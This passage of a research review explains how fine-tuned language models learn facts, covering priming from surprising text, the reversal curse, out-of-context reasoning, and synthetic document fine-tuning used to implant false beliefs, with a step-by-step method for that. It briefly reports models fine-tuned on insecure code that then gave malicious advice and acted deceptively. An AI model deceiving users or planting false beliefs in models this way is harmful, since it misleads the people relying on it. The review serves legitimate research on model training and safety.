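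The results with random labels count against the idea that models simply learn to guess, since the training rewarded unfounded answers equally in every case. They don't rule it out, because random labels look nothing like real places, and a model could learn to guess only when given such a label. The mixed names are also easier to distinguish from real names than the fully realistic names are.

### Partial knowledge and retention

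The formula implies that a model should lose partly known facts more easily than well-known ones, because their right answers have a smaller lead over rival answers. In the small Qwen model, accuracy on left-out facts in the "maybe known" group fell from about 64% to 43%, a loss of a third of the facts it had got right. Accuracy on highly known facts fell by about 13 points, a loss of a seventh. The two larger models lost 18–19 points on the "maybe known" group and 11–12 on the highly known one. Self-distillation prevented most of the loss in both groups.

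Leaving unknown facts out of the training data protects these two groups but can lower accuracy on the weakly known one. When the team trained the model only on highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known facts that were not in the training data fell from roughly 16% to 4–5%. After ordinary fine-tuning, which included unknown facts, it was about 14%. The team suggests that training on well-stored facts makes it harder for the model to recall the weakest ones.

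Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also studied forgetting. Before training, their model gave the right code for 43 of the gene terms, but it got 24 of these wrong at some point during training. The hazard of forgetting was about a tenth as high for terms in the training set as for terms left out. Latent knowledge gave no detectable protection, but with only 43 terms, the confidence interval for its hazard ratio ran from 0.16 to 4.65, which is compatible with both strong protection and serious harm.

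These experiments therefore give no sign that partial knowledge helps retention as it helps learning speed. A model can quickly learn a weakly held fact that is in the training data, but it can also quickly lose one that isn't. But this concerns facts that the model held before fine-tuning. None of the researchers taught a model half-known and unknown facts until it could answer both equally well, then trained it on unrelated text and compared what it retained. In the Wikipedia study, recall sometimes fell while the model was still training on the same pages, so repeated exposure did not guarantee retention.

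## Surprising text: learned, and leaked into unrelated answers

The fine-tuning experiments suggest that models learn facts fastest when they already partly know them. But training makes its largest corrections where a model's predictions are worst, so text that fits badly can change a model a great deal. Sun and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who used the text linking joy with vermilion, found that the lower the probability a model gives a text's key word before training, the more that word leaks into its answers to unrelated questions afterward. This effect, called priming, is the main evidence that seems to count against an advantage for ideas that fit what a model already knows.

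### Why an improbable word changes a model more

Let z_v be the score that a model gives to word v. When the correct word is y, the loss is

−ln p_y = ln(Σ e^(z_v)) − z_y

As z_y rises, the first term increases the loss at a rate of p_y and the second lowers it at a rate of 1. The gradient is therefore p_y − 1, as used in the Zorvathine example, so a training step raises the correct word's score in proportion to 1 − p_y. If the model already predicts that word with near certainty, the score barely changes.

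| Probability before training | Surprisal (nats) | Push on the score, 1 − p | Rise in score needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.99999 | 11.5 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

Surprisal is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The last column assumes that the other words' scores stay the same. The first push is only 11% larger for a word with probability 0.00001 than for a word with probability 0.1, but the rarer word's score has to change about five times as much in total. So surprise mainly keeps the pushes large for many more steps.

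In *ProFit* (2026), Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that the gradient over all the parameters is at least a constant times 1 − p if the parameters can change each word's score independently. This is only a minimum, so a less likely word won't necessarily cause a larger update than a more likely one. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same factor, and adds an upper limit, for reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs according to how highly they are rated. According to *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), positions where many next words are about equally likely tend to dominate the updates when fine-tuning data is scarce.

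### One odd text at a time

Sun and colleagues' dataset, Outlandish, contains 1,320 short texts, mostly generated with the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each text includes one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. The 110 texts for each keyword fall into 11 categories, which range from plain facts to randomly shuffled words. One true text mentions that most US states require teachers to have a degree, while a false one describes a compass needle that points towards the nearest haggis.

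The team ran a separate experiment for each text. They trained a model on ordinary data in batches of eight examples, and replaced one example per batch with the odd text for 20 consecutive batches when the ordinary data was instructions with responses, and usually for 40 when it was Wikipedia. They calculated the memorisation score from the keyword's probability in its own text, and the priming score from its probability after unrelated openings on the same theme.

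Both scores divide a word's probability after training by its probability before, so the memorisation score can't exceed 1 divided by the starting probability. That limit is 100,000 for a word that starts at 0.00001 and 10 for a word that starts at 0.1. Surprising words therefore score higher partly because they start with lower probabilities. This doesn't affect comparisons of priming scores between texts with the same keyword, because all 110 texts share the same openings and the same starting probabilities after them.

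Sun and colleagues compared priming with eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's loss on the whole text. The keyword's probability in its own text was the most consistent predictor. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. They found this pattern in two sizes of PaLM-2, in an instruction-tuned version called FLAN, in Gemma-2B and in Llama-7B.

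Priming was strong enough to displace answers to which the model had previously assigned fairly high probability. After training on the vermilion text, a model described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The word also appeared in answers about sand and human skin. The effect was much weaker but still present for questions about countries or jobs. This partly agrees with the theory, which predicts more interference between similar inputs. A sentence about the colour of sand closely resembles one about the colour of joy, even though sand and joy have no logical connection.

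In PaLM-2-XS, three presentations of a text, 20 batches apart, were enough to show a clear relationship between surprise and priming. The relationship also held with gaps of 1 to 50 batches. When two odd texts with different themes were used in training at once, each caused about as much priming as one text did alone.

However, these exposures were very concentrated. The odd text made up an eighth of every batch that contained it, whereas Chang and colleagues' invented passages shared each pretraining step with more than 2,000 other sequences. Three documents in a large pretraining run would probably have a much smaller effect.

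The experiments mainly test the first sense of fit, whether the wording is predictable. A word can be surprising without contradicting anything. One of the deliberately boring texts describes a sculpture in a gallery and ends, "I heard someone say the artist was from Tajikistan." The sentence is plausible, but "Tajikistan" is an unlikely word there because many other countries would fit equally well. Conversely, a false claim can contain a predictable keyword if the earlier sentences lead up to it.

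### Spreading out the surprise

A correlation between surprise and priming could come from some other feature of odd texts, so Sun and colleagues reduced the surprise directly. They had Gemini rewrite the texts that had caused the most priming, adding an explanation and a closely related word before the keyword. For example, one text gives vermilion as the main colour of a ripe banana. The new version first calls the banana "a bright red-orange color" and then gives vermilion as the more accurate name. The claim is the same, but "vermilion" is far less surprising after "red-orange".

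The rewriting, which the team calls the stepping-stone method, greatly raised the keyword's probability before training. The median priming score then fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by about 50% in Gemma-2B and Llama-7B, and the models still learned the original texts.

The stepping-stone result is better evidence that surprise causes priming than the correlation is, because the researchers changed the surprise while keeping the keyword and most of the content. But they had picked the four most extreme texts for each keyword, and extreme cases tend to look milder when tested again. Two comparisons help to rule out this explanation, because both reduced priming by less than the stepping-stone method did. In one, Gemini reworded the texts and the team shuffled the sentences. In the other, Gemini wrote out what would follow if the claims were true.

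The fall in the priming score could still overstate the benefit, because the score counts only the keyword. A model that started describing sand as "red-orange" instead of "vermilion" would seem to have improved. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the score to synonyms and related terms, which would test for this. It is also unclear how many texts the experiment used. The main text reports 48, from all 12 keywords, but an appendix lists this experiment among those that used only four keywords, which would make 16.

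### Removing the largest updates

The team's other remedy, "ignore-topk", changes the training instead of the text. After training, they reset the parameters that had changed the most to their earlier values and kept all the other changes. Resetting the top 4% had only a mild effect, but resetting the top 8% nearly eliminated priming in PaLM-2.

| Model | Fall in priming with stepping stones | Fall in priming after resetting the largest 8% of changes |
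|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-2B | about 50% | about 70% |
| Llama-7B | about 50% | about 50% |

The memorisation score stayed largely intact, and PaLM-2 still predicted ordinary Wikipedia text as well as before. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident. They had expected the largest changes to be the most useful. Keeping only the top 15% preserved memorisation, but it also preserved priming. Keeping only the next 15% reduced priming. A model therefore seems able to store the same text in more than one part of its update, and the largest changes cause most of the priming.

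An earlier experiment by the same group suggests the opposite. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Sun, Miller and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on an odd fact, then removed the largest 20% of the resulting parameter changes. Afterwards, the model failed to predict any of the fact's keywords. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier experiment removed more of the update and used a stricter test, counting a keyword as recalled only if it was the model's top prediction. If training raises a word's probability from 0.00001 to 0.9 and resetting some parameters lowers it to 0.09, the word may no longer be the top prediction, but its memorisation score is still 9,000. Ignore-topk may therefore reduce recall more than the later results suggest.

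Other researchers leave surprising words out of the loss altogether. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) excludes words to which an existing model gives a low probability (high perplexity). Liu and colleagues exclude every word whose current probability is below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, their Qwen3-4B model solved 82.5% of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy fell to 55.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on 2,000 instructions with responses, but rose to 87.6% when they left out the improbable words. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method made almost no difference to the average score on five tests.

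Liu and colleagues' results support the idea that updates from surprising words can harm other abilities, but their method isn't suitable for teaching new facts. They found that the improbable words in worked answers were mostly interchangeable phrasing, which a model can safely ignore. In a document about something new, the improbable word is often the new fact itself. A model that skipped "vermilion" would learn little from the text about joy. The stepping-stone method avoids this problem by keeping the surprising word and making it easier to predict.

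### Looking for a mechanism

Sun and colleagues describe the mechanism behind priming as unknown. One obvious possible explanation is that a surprising text requires a larger total change to the model, and larger changes affect unrelated answers more. Priming should then increase with memorisation. Over the first five training steps, the two scores rose together in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma-2B or Llama-7B. Architecture alone can't explain the difference, because FLAN also differed significantly from PaLM-2 despite having the same architecture.

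The gradient formula can't account for the threshold either. It gives a word with probability 0.001 almost the same initial gradient as a word with probability 0.00001, and the total change required grows with surprisal without a jump at 0.001. The team also used Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, which further weakens the link between a large gradient and a large step.

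Another test suggests that priming depends on changing the weights. When the team put an odd text in the prompt instead of training on it, the relationship between surprise and priming was much weaker, even though the prompt asked the model to accept the story as true and draw strange consequences from it.

### Whether surprising facts last longer

The priming scores were measured straight after training, so they don't show retention. The 2024 experiments measured retention, and their results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Sun and colleagues wrote five false facts, including one that clouds are sheep that graze the sky. For each, they also wrote a mundane text and a jumbled text with the same keywords. They mixed one text at a time into the fine-tuning data, then continued training without it. The model kept predicting keywords from the false facts for more than 10,000 steps, but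 it forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much sooner.

After as few as ten presentations, the model still recalled some keywords 10,000 steps later. When the team instead repeated a false fact at regular intervals, one presentation every 1,200 steps was enough for perfect recall of the keywords. Retention was far better than Chang and colleagues' pretraining results would suggest, but each batch contained only two examples, so the false fact made up half of any batch it appeared in. Also, the later training used instructions and responses, which may have had little to do with clouds or sheep.

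The team also compared the direction of the parameter changes from different texts, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Two successive blocks of training on a false fact scored 0.88. Training on the false fact and training on the ordinary task scored 0.003, so the ordinary task barely opposed the changes made by the false fact. This could explain why the false facts lasted, but not why they outlasted the mundane texts, unless the changes from the mundane texts overlapped more with those from the ordinary task.

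Sun and colleagues conclude that models best remember facts that are neither completely familiar nor completely random. Five facts are weak evidence for this, and the mundane texts differ from the false ones in more than plausibility. The counterpart to the text about clouds describes a farm with sheep, a tomato and dreams about gnomes. Another mundane text calls Earth "epistemically smaller than Uranus", because it had to include the keyword "epistemic". The false facts may have lasted because each one tied its keywords to a single distinctive topic, whereas each mundane text covered several. A fairer test would change one word in otherwise identical sentences.

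### Contradictions that models learn slowly

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, came closer to this with short statements. They trained models from the GPT-2 family on 2,000 facts, such as an actress's mother tongue, then trained them on either 1,000 facts about invented people and things or 1,000 statements that contradicted facts the models had recently learned. With full fine-tuning, the models needed twice as many epochs to learn the contradictions as to learn the new facts. With LoRA and a fixed amount of training, they learned the new facts better than the contradictions.

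Contradicting facts also lowered accuracy on other facts more than adding new ones did. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, the smallest model still got about 93% of the original 2,000 right. Contradicting just 10 to 100 facts, none of them among the original 2,000, could push accuracy on the originals below 60%. The larger GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J showed the same tendency.

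These results match McClelland's penguin example, in which the new information was slow to learn and disrupted existing knowledge. They also suggest that priming is compatible with faster learning of fitting facts, because a fact that conflicts with what a model knows can take more exposures to learn and still affect other answers more. A high memorisation score doesn't contradict this. As with gain per exposure, an improbable word can score higher than a fitting one without being the model's top answer.

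The difference in results between the new facts and the contradictions may partly reflect how much their names overlapped with those in the original facts, since the new facts had unfamiliar subjects while the contradictions were about subjects the model had just studied. The contradictions also clashed with facts from recent fine-tuning, not with knowledge the model built up during pretraining. Clemente and colleagues' experiment is still the closest independent check on Sun and colleagues' findings. No outside team seems to have repeated the Outlandish experiments, and all the models in them are small or old by 2026 standards.

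Priming also doesn't show that a model has accepted a claim. The text about vermilion bananas begins by calling the claim nonsense, and the shuffled texts contain no claim, yet priming is scored the same way for them as for any other text. A model might describe sand as vermilion and still answer "yellow" when someone asks about bananas. To find out whether it treats an implausible claim as true, researchers would have to ask it what follows from the claim and challenge its answers.

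## From reciting a fact to drawing conclusions from it

A model that has learned the sentence "Cooled below −10 °C, Zorvathine melts" can finish it when given the first half, but may not work out that a flask made of Zorvathine is a bad place to keep liquid nitrogen. The training loss measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether it can answer other questions that depend on the same fact.

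### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can fail to draw even the simplest conclusion from a fact, which is the same fact the other way round. The team made up facts about celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", and wrote each fact in 30 wordings. For 30 facts the name always came before the description, and for another 30 the description always came first. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on these wordings and then asked it about the facts in new words.

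| Order in training | Right answers, question in the same order | Right answers, question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Where accuracy was zero, the model doesn't seem to have learned the link even partially. When it had seen the name first and the question gave the description, the right name was no more probable than the name of another invented celebrity. Changing the model size, using a much larger dataset and adding 30 facts that appeared in both orders made no difference. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, though, so the problem lies in what training stores.

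The formula for one training step in the first section explains why. The error signal, G, concerns the words that the model is trained to predict. A step on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." raises the probability of the words in the description. Even if the model treated the opposite question as very similar, the step would raise the probability of those same words there too, and would not make "Daphne Barrington" a more likely answer.

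Berglund and colleagues looked for the same effect in real knowledge by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent correctly 79% of the time, for instance Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked about the parents it had just named, it identified the famous child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries counted as a success. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text mentioned the parent before the child, and the company may have trained it to avoid questions about private people. But Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama models without such training.

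Changing the training can remove much of the effect. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, a model with a different training objective, on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which also helped. In ordinary training, though, even thirty wordings of a fact help little with a question if none of them states the fact in the order the question needs.

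### Five versions of a biography

A model can also fail to answer a question that asks for a fact in the same direction as its training text states it. Allen-Zhu and Li found this before their experiment on storage capacity. They pretrained small models on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave each person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose biographies were in the pretraining data but who appeared in none of the fine-tuning questions.

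| Biographies of each person | Right answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in the same fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, in shuffled order | 96.6% |

After 540 passes through the single biographies, the model could recite them almost perfectly, so too few exposures can't explain the low score in the first row. To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read each detail from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named it. With five shuffled versions, it identified the employer nearly every time as soon as the model had read the person's name.

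The first model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the sentences before it. In effect, it had learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied communications at MIT works at Meta. A question that gives only the name leaves out those clues. This would also explain why the birth date was an exception, with the model answering a third of the questions about it, since the date always came straight after the name. Shuffling the sentences leaves the name as the only reliable clue, so the model has to link every detail to it.

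Two methods produced good answers without rewriting every biography. When pretraining included questions and answers about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the others from a single biography each. Giving only some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, several versions of their biography also raised accuracy for people with just one. Similarly, Zucchet and colleagues' model learned new people more easily after learning about others.

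### Twenty-four examples of one fact

Allen-Zhu and Li asked their models only for details that the biographies stated. O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied training examples also help a model apply a fact or combine it with something else. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on one invented fact at a time. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 different examples that reworded the fact, asked about it, drew a consequence from it or contrasted it with what people would normally expect.

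Models trained on repeated statements scored 26–28 percentage points higher on lenient accuracy than on strict accuracy, so they often gave the fact when the question called for a conclusion from it. The gap was 3–4 points for models trained on varied examples. The pattern held for both model sizes, and with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the smaller model.

More repetition didn't close the gap. When training went from 24 steps to 192, recall and paraphrase accuracy stayed high, but accuracy on the three kinds of question that go beyond recall didn't consistently improve. A second control tested whether the varied examples had helped only by giving away the conclusions. It used 24 examples that only restated the fact or asked for it, and the gap still fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. These examples never showed the fact being applied, so the models must have drawn the conclusions using what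 they already knew about, say, cups and liquid nitrogen.

Most of these facts contradict ordinary knowledge, as Zorvathine does. A model can therefore learn to use a claim that conflicts with what it already knows. The experiment had no comparison group of facts that fit, so it doesn't show whether those would have been easier to learn to use.

### Which uses survive later training

O'Neill and colleagues then taught the 4-billion-parameter model 20 facts one after another and tested it on the first 19. Strict accuracy on those earlier facts was 1% when every fact was taught with repeated statements and 46% when every fact was taught with varied examples. On a second set of facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%. These scores combine recall, paraphrase, application and composition (combining the fact with other knowledge), but exclude questions about how a fact differs from the ordinary case.

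Application and composition alone scored 45.6% after varied examples, almost the same as the pooled score. Recall and paraphrase therefore seem to have been retained no better than the harder uses. These averages don't show that a model loses the ability to reason from a fact before it loses the fact itself.

Retention depended on how the model learned the later facts. In another experiment, the team taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the training for each part separately. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after all the training.

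| Training on the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied wording therefore didn't detectably protect the fact it taught, which agrees with the weak evidence from Chang and colleagues' paraphrased passages. But when later facts were taught in varied wording, learning them did less damage to what the model had already learned. This may be because repeating one sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on different sentences. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control the size of the change, so they can't separate its effect from that of variety itself.

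The models hadn't fully lost the facts they could no longer use. In 54 cases after training on repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact, but in the median case the log probability of a sentence stating that fact had kept 69% of its original gain. These facts would count as mostly retained by Chang and colleagues' measure but as lost by question answering. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later. Even with varied examples, training on the 20 facts also lowered the model's average on a set of general tests from 81.0% to 62.3%.

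### Stored but out of reach

If a model fails a question, it may have stored the fact badly, or it may not know how to get from that kind of question to the fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these possibilities by training in two stages. They used Pythia-410M, a small open model, and made-up countries with made-up capitals.

In the first stage, one copy of the model saw 1,000 facts only as statements ("The capital of A is B"). Another copy saw the same facts in five forms, including a question, a short dialogue and "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, both copies had identical training on 1,000 new facts, all as statements, and saw each fact about 11 times. Any difference in how they answered questions about the new facts had to come from the first stage.

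| Prompt about a new fact | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Neither stage used the last three prompts. The first copy's accuracy on the third prompt stayed at zero even after four times as much training on the new facts. The end of the prompt mattered most. When the third prompt ended in "is" instead of a colon, the first copy's accuracy rose from zero to 94.8%, so it had already learned the capitals.

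The first stage didn't need to contain true or related facts. When it paired each country with another country's capital, the model later got 63.9% of the new capitals right on the third prompt. When it covered currencies instead, the model got 90.0% right. When the second stage showed 5% of the new facts in the five forms, accuracy on the rest, which appeared only as statements, rose from zero to 38.1%. Using the same number of reworded statements instead raised it to only 0.3%. Training on varied forms helps a model retrieve facts when those forms include the kind of request people will make.

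Jang and colleagues also repaired retrieval inside the model. They replaced the third prompt's internal state just before the answer with the state from a prompt that worked. Accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%, and it was almost as high when the working prompt concerned a different country or even a currency. In those cases the replacement state couldn't have carried the answer, so it must have indicated, roughly, that a capital was needed and where to find it. Shifting this state only during training on the new facts raised later accuracy on the second prompt from 2.4% to 94.3%.

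This fault differs from the one in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, where the model had linked the employer to the wrong clues. Here each sentence held one fact, and the model linked it to the right country. The fault may also be rarer in larger models, whose pretraining data includes most forms of question. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 60.3% on the third prompt without help from the first stage. Still, a comparison of how well a model learns claims that do and don't fit what it already knows needs to test both with forms of question that the model handles equally well. Otherwise, a retrieval problem could be mistaken for a failure to learn.

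### Facts that no document states

So far, every fact has appeared somewhere in the training text. *Connecting the Dots* tested whether models could infer a fact that was never stated there. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and a place identified only by a code name, such as City 50337. Five codes stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden place, so that no single example would reveal which city it was.

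After one pass through 5,045 examples per place, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also put 57% of their probability on a typical food of the right country when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, though no example mentioned food or countries. The models had inferred roughly where each place was and could then use what they had already learned about that location.

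Exact distances to three known cities are nearly always enough to fix a point on a map, so 5,045 noisy distances give far more information than the problem requires. Treutlein and colleagues didn't look for the smallest number that would work. Their other tasks also used thousands of examples. For arithmetic functions with random names, about 5,000 input-output examples involved each function, and the models could then write definitions for most of the simple ones. When the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, models trained on 6,000 documents did better than guessing but still performed poorly.

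In a task with biased coins, the models had to combine evidence from many examples, because telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. Of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models, 22 could be sorted correctly by the coin they had trained on, using the probabilities they gave to each bias.

The reversal curse also doesn't seem to apply to the function task. After training only on examples where the input came before the output, the models could often recover the input from the output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this works because the models already know how to invert simple functions. Models have no comparable skill to use for Daphne Barrington, since no general rule leads from a film to its director. The models struggled with more complicated functions, but they could define functions with unusual constants,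 such as x + 883, so they weren't limited to formulas they had probably seen many times.

### Pointing to something the model already represents

The city results suggest how narrow training could have broad effects. If a model can learn to treat the code City 50337 as another name for Paris, it doesn't have to learn the city's food, language and country separately. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shortcut inside Gemma 3 12B. They repeated the city and function tasks and added one in which the model learned to always pick the riskier of two options, or always the safer one. The model could afterwards describe its own attitude to risk, even though no example labelled the options as risky or safe.

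The researchers trained LoRA on one layer and recorded what it added to the model's internal state at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along a single direction. LoRA can make a different change for every input, but here it learned to add varying amounts of the same vector everywhere. For the cautious model, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Training one fixed vector directly, without LoRA, worked about as well.

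Wang and colleagues hypothesize that the model already represents the general idea and other parts of the model use it for many tasks, so fine-tuning only has to find and strengthen it. This would be an extreme case of McClelland's cardinal example, in which the network quickly learned to connect a new input to its existing representation of a bird.

The learned vector hardly resembled the difference between the model's representations of a function's code name and of the known function, although it should have if the code name had simply come to stand for that function. Training again from a different random start gave a different vector. Many vectors may have the same effect later in the model, but this has not been shown. The model also showed almost no generalisation on the city and function tasks when LoRA could change every layer instead of one, perhaps because it had more freedom to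 memorise the examples.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code for people who hadn't asked for it. The models then also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change. A plausible reading is that models associate unrequested sabotage, but not teaching examples, with a kind of character they know from pretraining.

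### Variety and existing structure

When O'Neill and colleagues kept the facts the same but changed how varied the documents were, the models' use of the facts changed a great deal. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran roughly the opposite test. They presented new facts in many wordings and varied the kind of knowledge the facts could connect to.

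In one study, researchers invented characters and taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, who each character had married and where the spouse was born. Every question and answer came in 30 wordings. For 450 characters, the training also included questions that joined the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?". For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts. The models recalled these facts almost perfectly and could usually join them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer without writing out that step, they did no better than chance.

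The result was different when one of the two facts came from pretraining. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often immediately name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. The new fact only had to link Kevin to Python, because the model had already learned who created Python.

Balesni and colleagues tested one explanation for why models fail to combine two new facts, which is that the facts are stored in the wrong order. A model processes text through its layers in sequence, so it must look up the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. If training placed the facts in layers at random, about half the pairs would still be in a usable order and accuracy would be above chance. Accuracy was only at chance level, so storage order can't be the whole problem. Forcing the first fact into early layers and the second into later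 ones didn't help, and neither did extra training that pushed the model to represent the spouse before answering.

Variety in the new documents lets a model recall a fact when given the right name and the right kind of question, while drawing conclusions from the fact depends largely on the existing structure of the model's knowledge. Both seem necessary for the model to use the fact broadly. But the two partly overlap, because pretraining text mentions Python and its creator in more varied settings than 30 templates can provide for a new fact. Separating their effects would require teaching a model equally varied sets of facts that differ only in how well they connect to what it already knows.

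Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two new facts without writing out any steps when both facts appeared in the same training document. A model may therefore be unable to connect a new drug with a new disease if a handful of documents introduce them separately, but one document that discusses both could be enough, given sufficient training on it.

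## Implanted false claims: how plausibility affects what the model believes

A model that draws conclusions from a claim may still give it up as soon as someone objects. O'Neill and colleagues' models could work out what Zorvathine's odd melting point meant for a flask, but nobody challenged them by saying that metals don't behave that way. Other researchers have trained models on thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, then challenged the models about it. Because the claims range in plausibility from invented news to a new law of gravity, these experiments are the most direct evidence on whether models more readily absorb claims that fit what they already know.

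### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a finished model on machine-written documents that all assume the chosen claim. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe the steps that they used at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models:

1. The researchers start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, with background and supporting detail.
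2. A language model summarises this description as a set of key facts. For each one, it lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as news articles and textbooks.
3. The language model turns each kind into specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It then criticises and revises every document to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
5. The researchers fine-tune the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. They usually make one pass through 40,000 documents, though some runs used as few as 10,000 or as many as 80,000.

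The documents in a later version of this method average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them hold about 20 million tokens on a single claim.

Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts. They tested for belief with multiple-choice and open questions. In their hardest test, they gave the model full descriptions of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely to be right.

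The researchers sorted their false claims into three groups. The first was about events after the model's training text ended, such as the claim that an airliner landed safely in South Korea in December 2024, when in fact it crashed. The second was about earlier events. The third was "egregiously false" claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter.

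The models took up most of the claims, but the less plausible a group of claims was, the lower the models scored on the hardest test. After training on the gravity documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse-cube law to solve a physics problem, but it identified that law as false when the prompt described it side by side with the inverse-square law.

Wang and colleagues chose surprising real events, so models often favored the false versions even before training. This partly explains the high scores for recent events.

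More capable models were no more resistant to the false claims. Three Claude models of increasing capability believed the egregious claims to about the same degree, and in two other series of models the main belief scores stayed flat or rose with size. Training on more documents increased belief in every model tested. For Llama 3.3 70B, making more passes through the documents also increased belief, and full fine-tuning worked better than LoRA.

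Wang and colleagues also tested retention once, by fine-tuning the models further on worked mathematics problems. Belief in the implanted claims did not fall. This suggests that implanted claims can last through further training, but the mathematics problems weren't designed to correct false claims about cakes or court cases.

### Belief depth

A model could pass many of these tests by repeating what it had read. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) therefore measures belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It uses three tests, illustrated here with the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

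| Test | What a deep belief requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | The model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly | Estimating how much a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens |
| Robustness | The model keeps the claim under challenge and after further thought | Debating a second model that argues against the claim for four turns |
| Internal representation | The model's internal state for the claim resembles its state for true statements | Applying a classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones |

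The team implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that a model reads before the user's question) and kept the one that worked best. For direct weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the object that the model links to a subject, for example from 350 °F to 450 °F for "best temperature for cakes". For document training, they mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also began each synthetic document with a short marker, which they excluded from the loss. Without the web pages and the marker, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated answers, much as in priming.

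Prompting generalized well, in that models used the claim when they wrote code or made estimates, but they often abandoned it in debate or when told to examine their beliefs. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that prompting matched or beat document training for plausible claims but did much worse for egregious ones.

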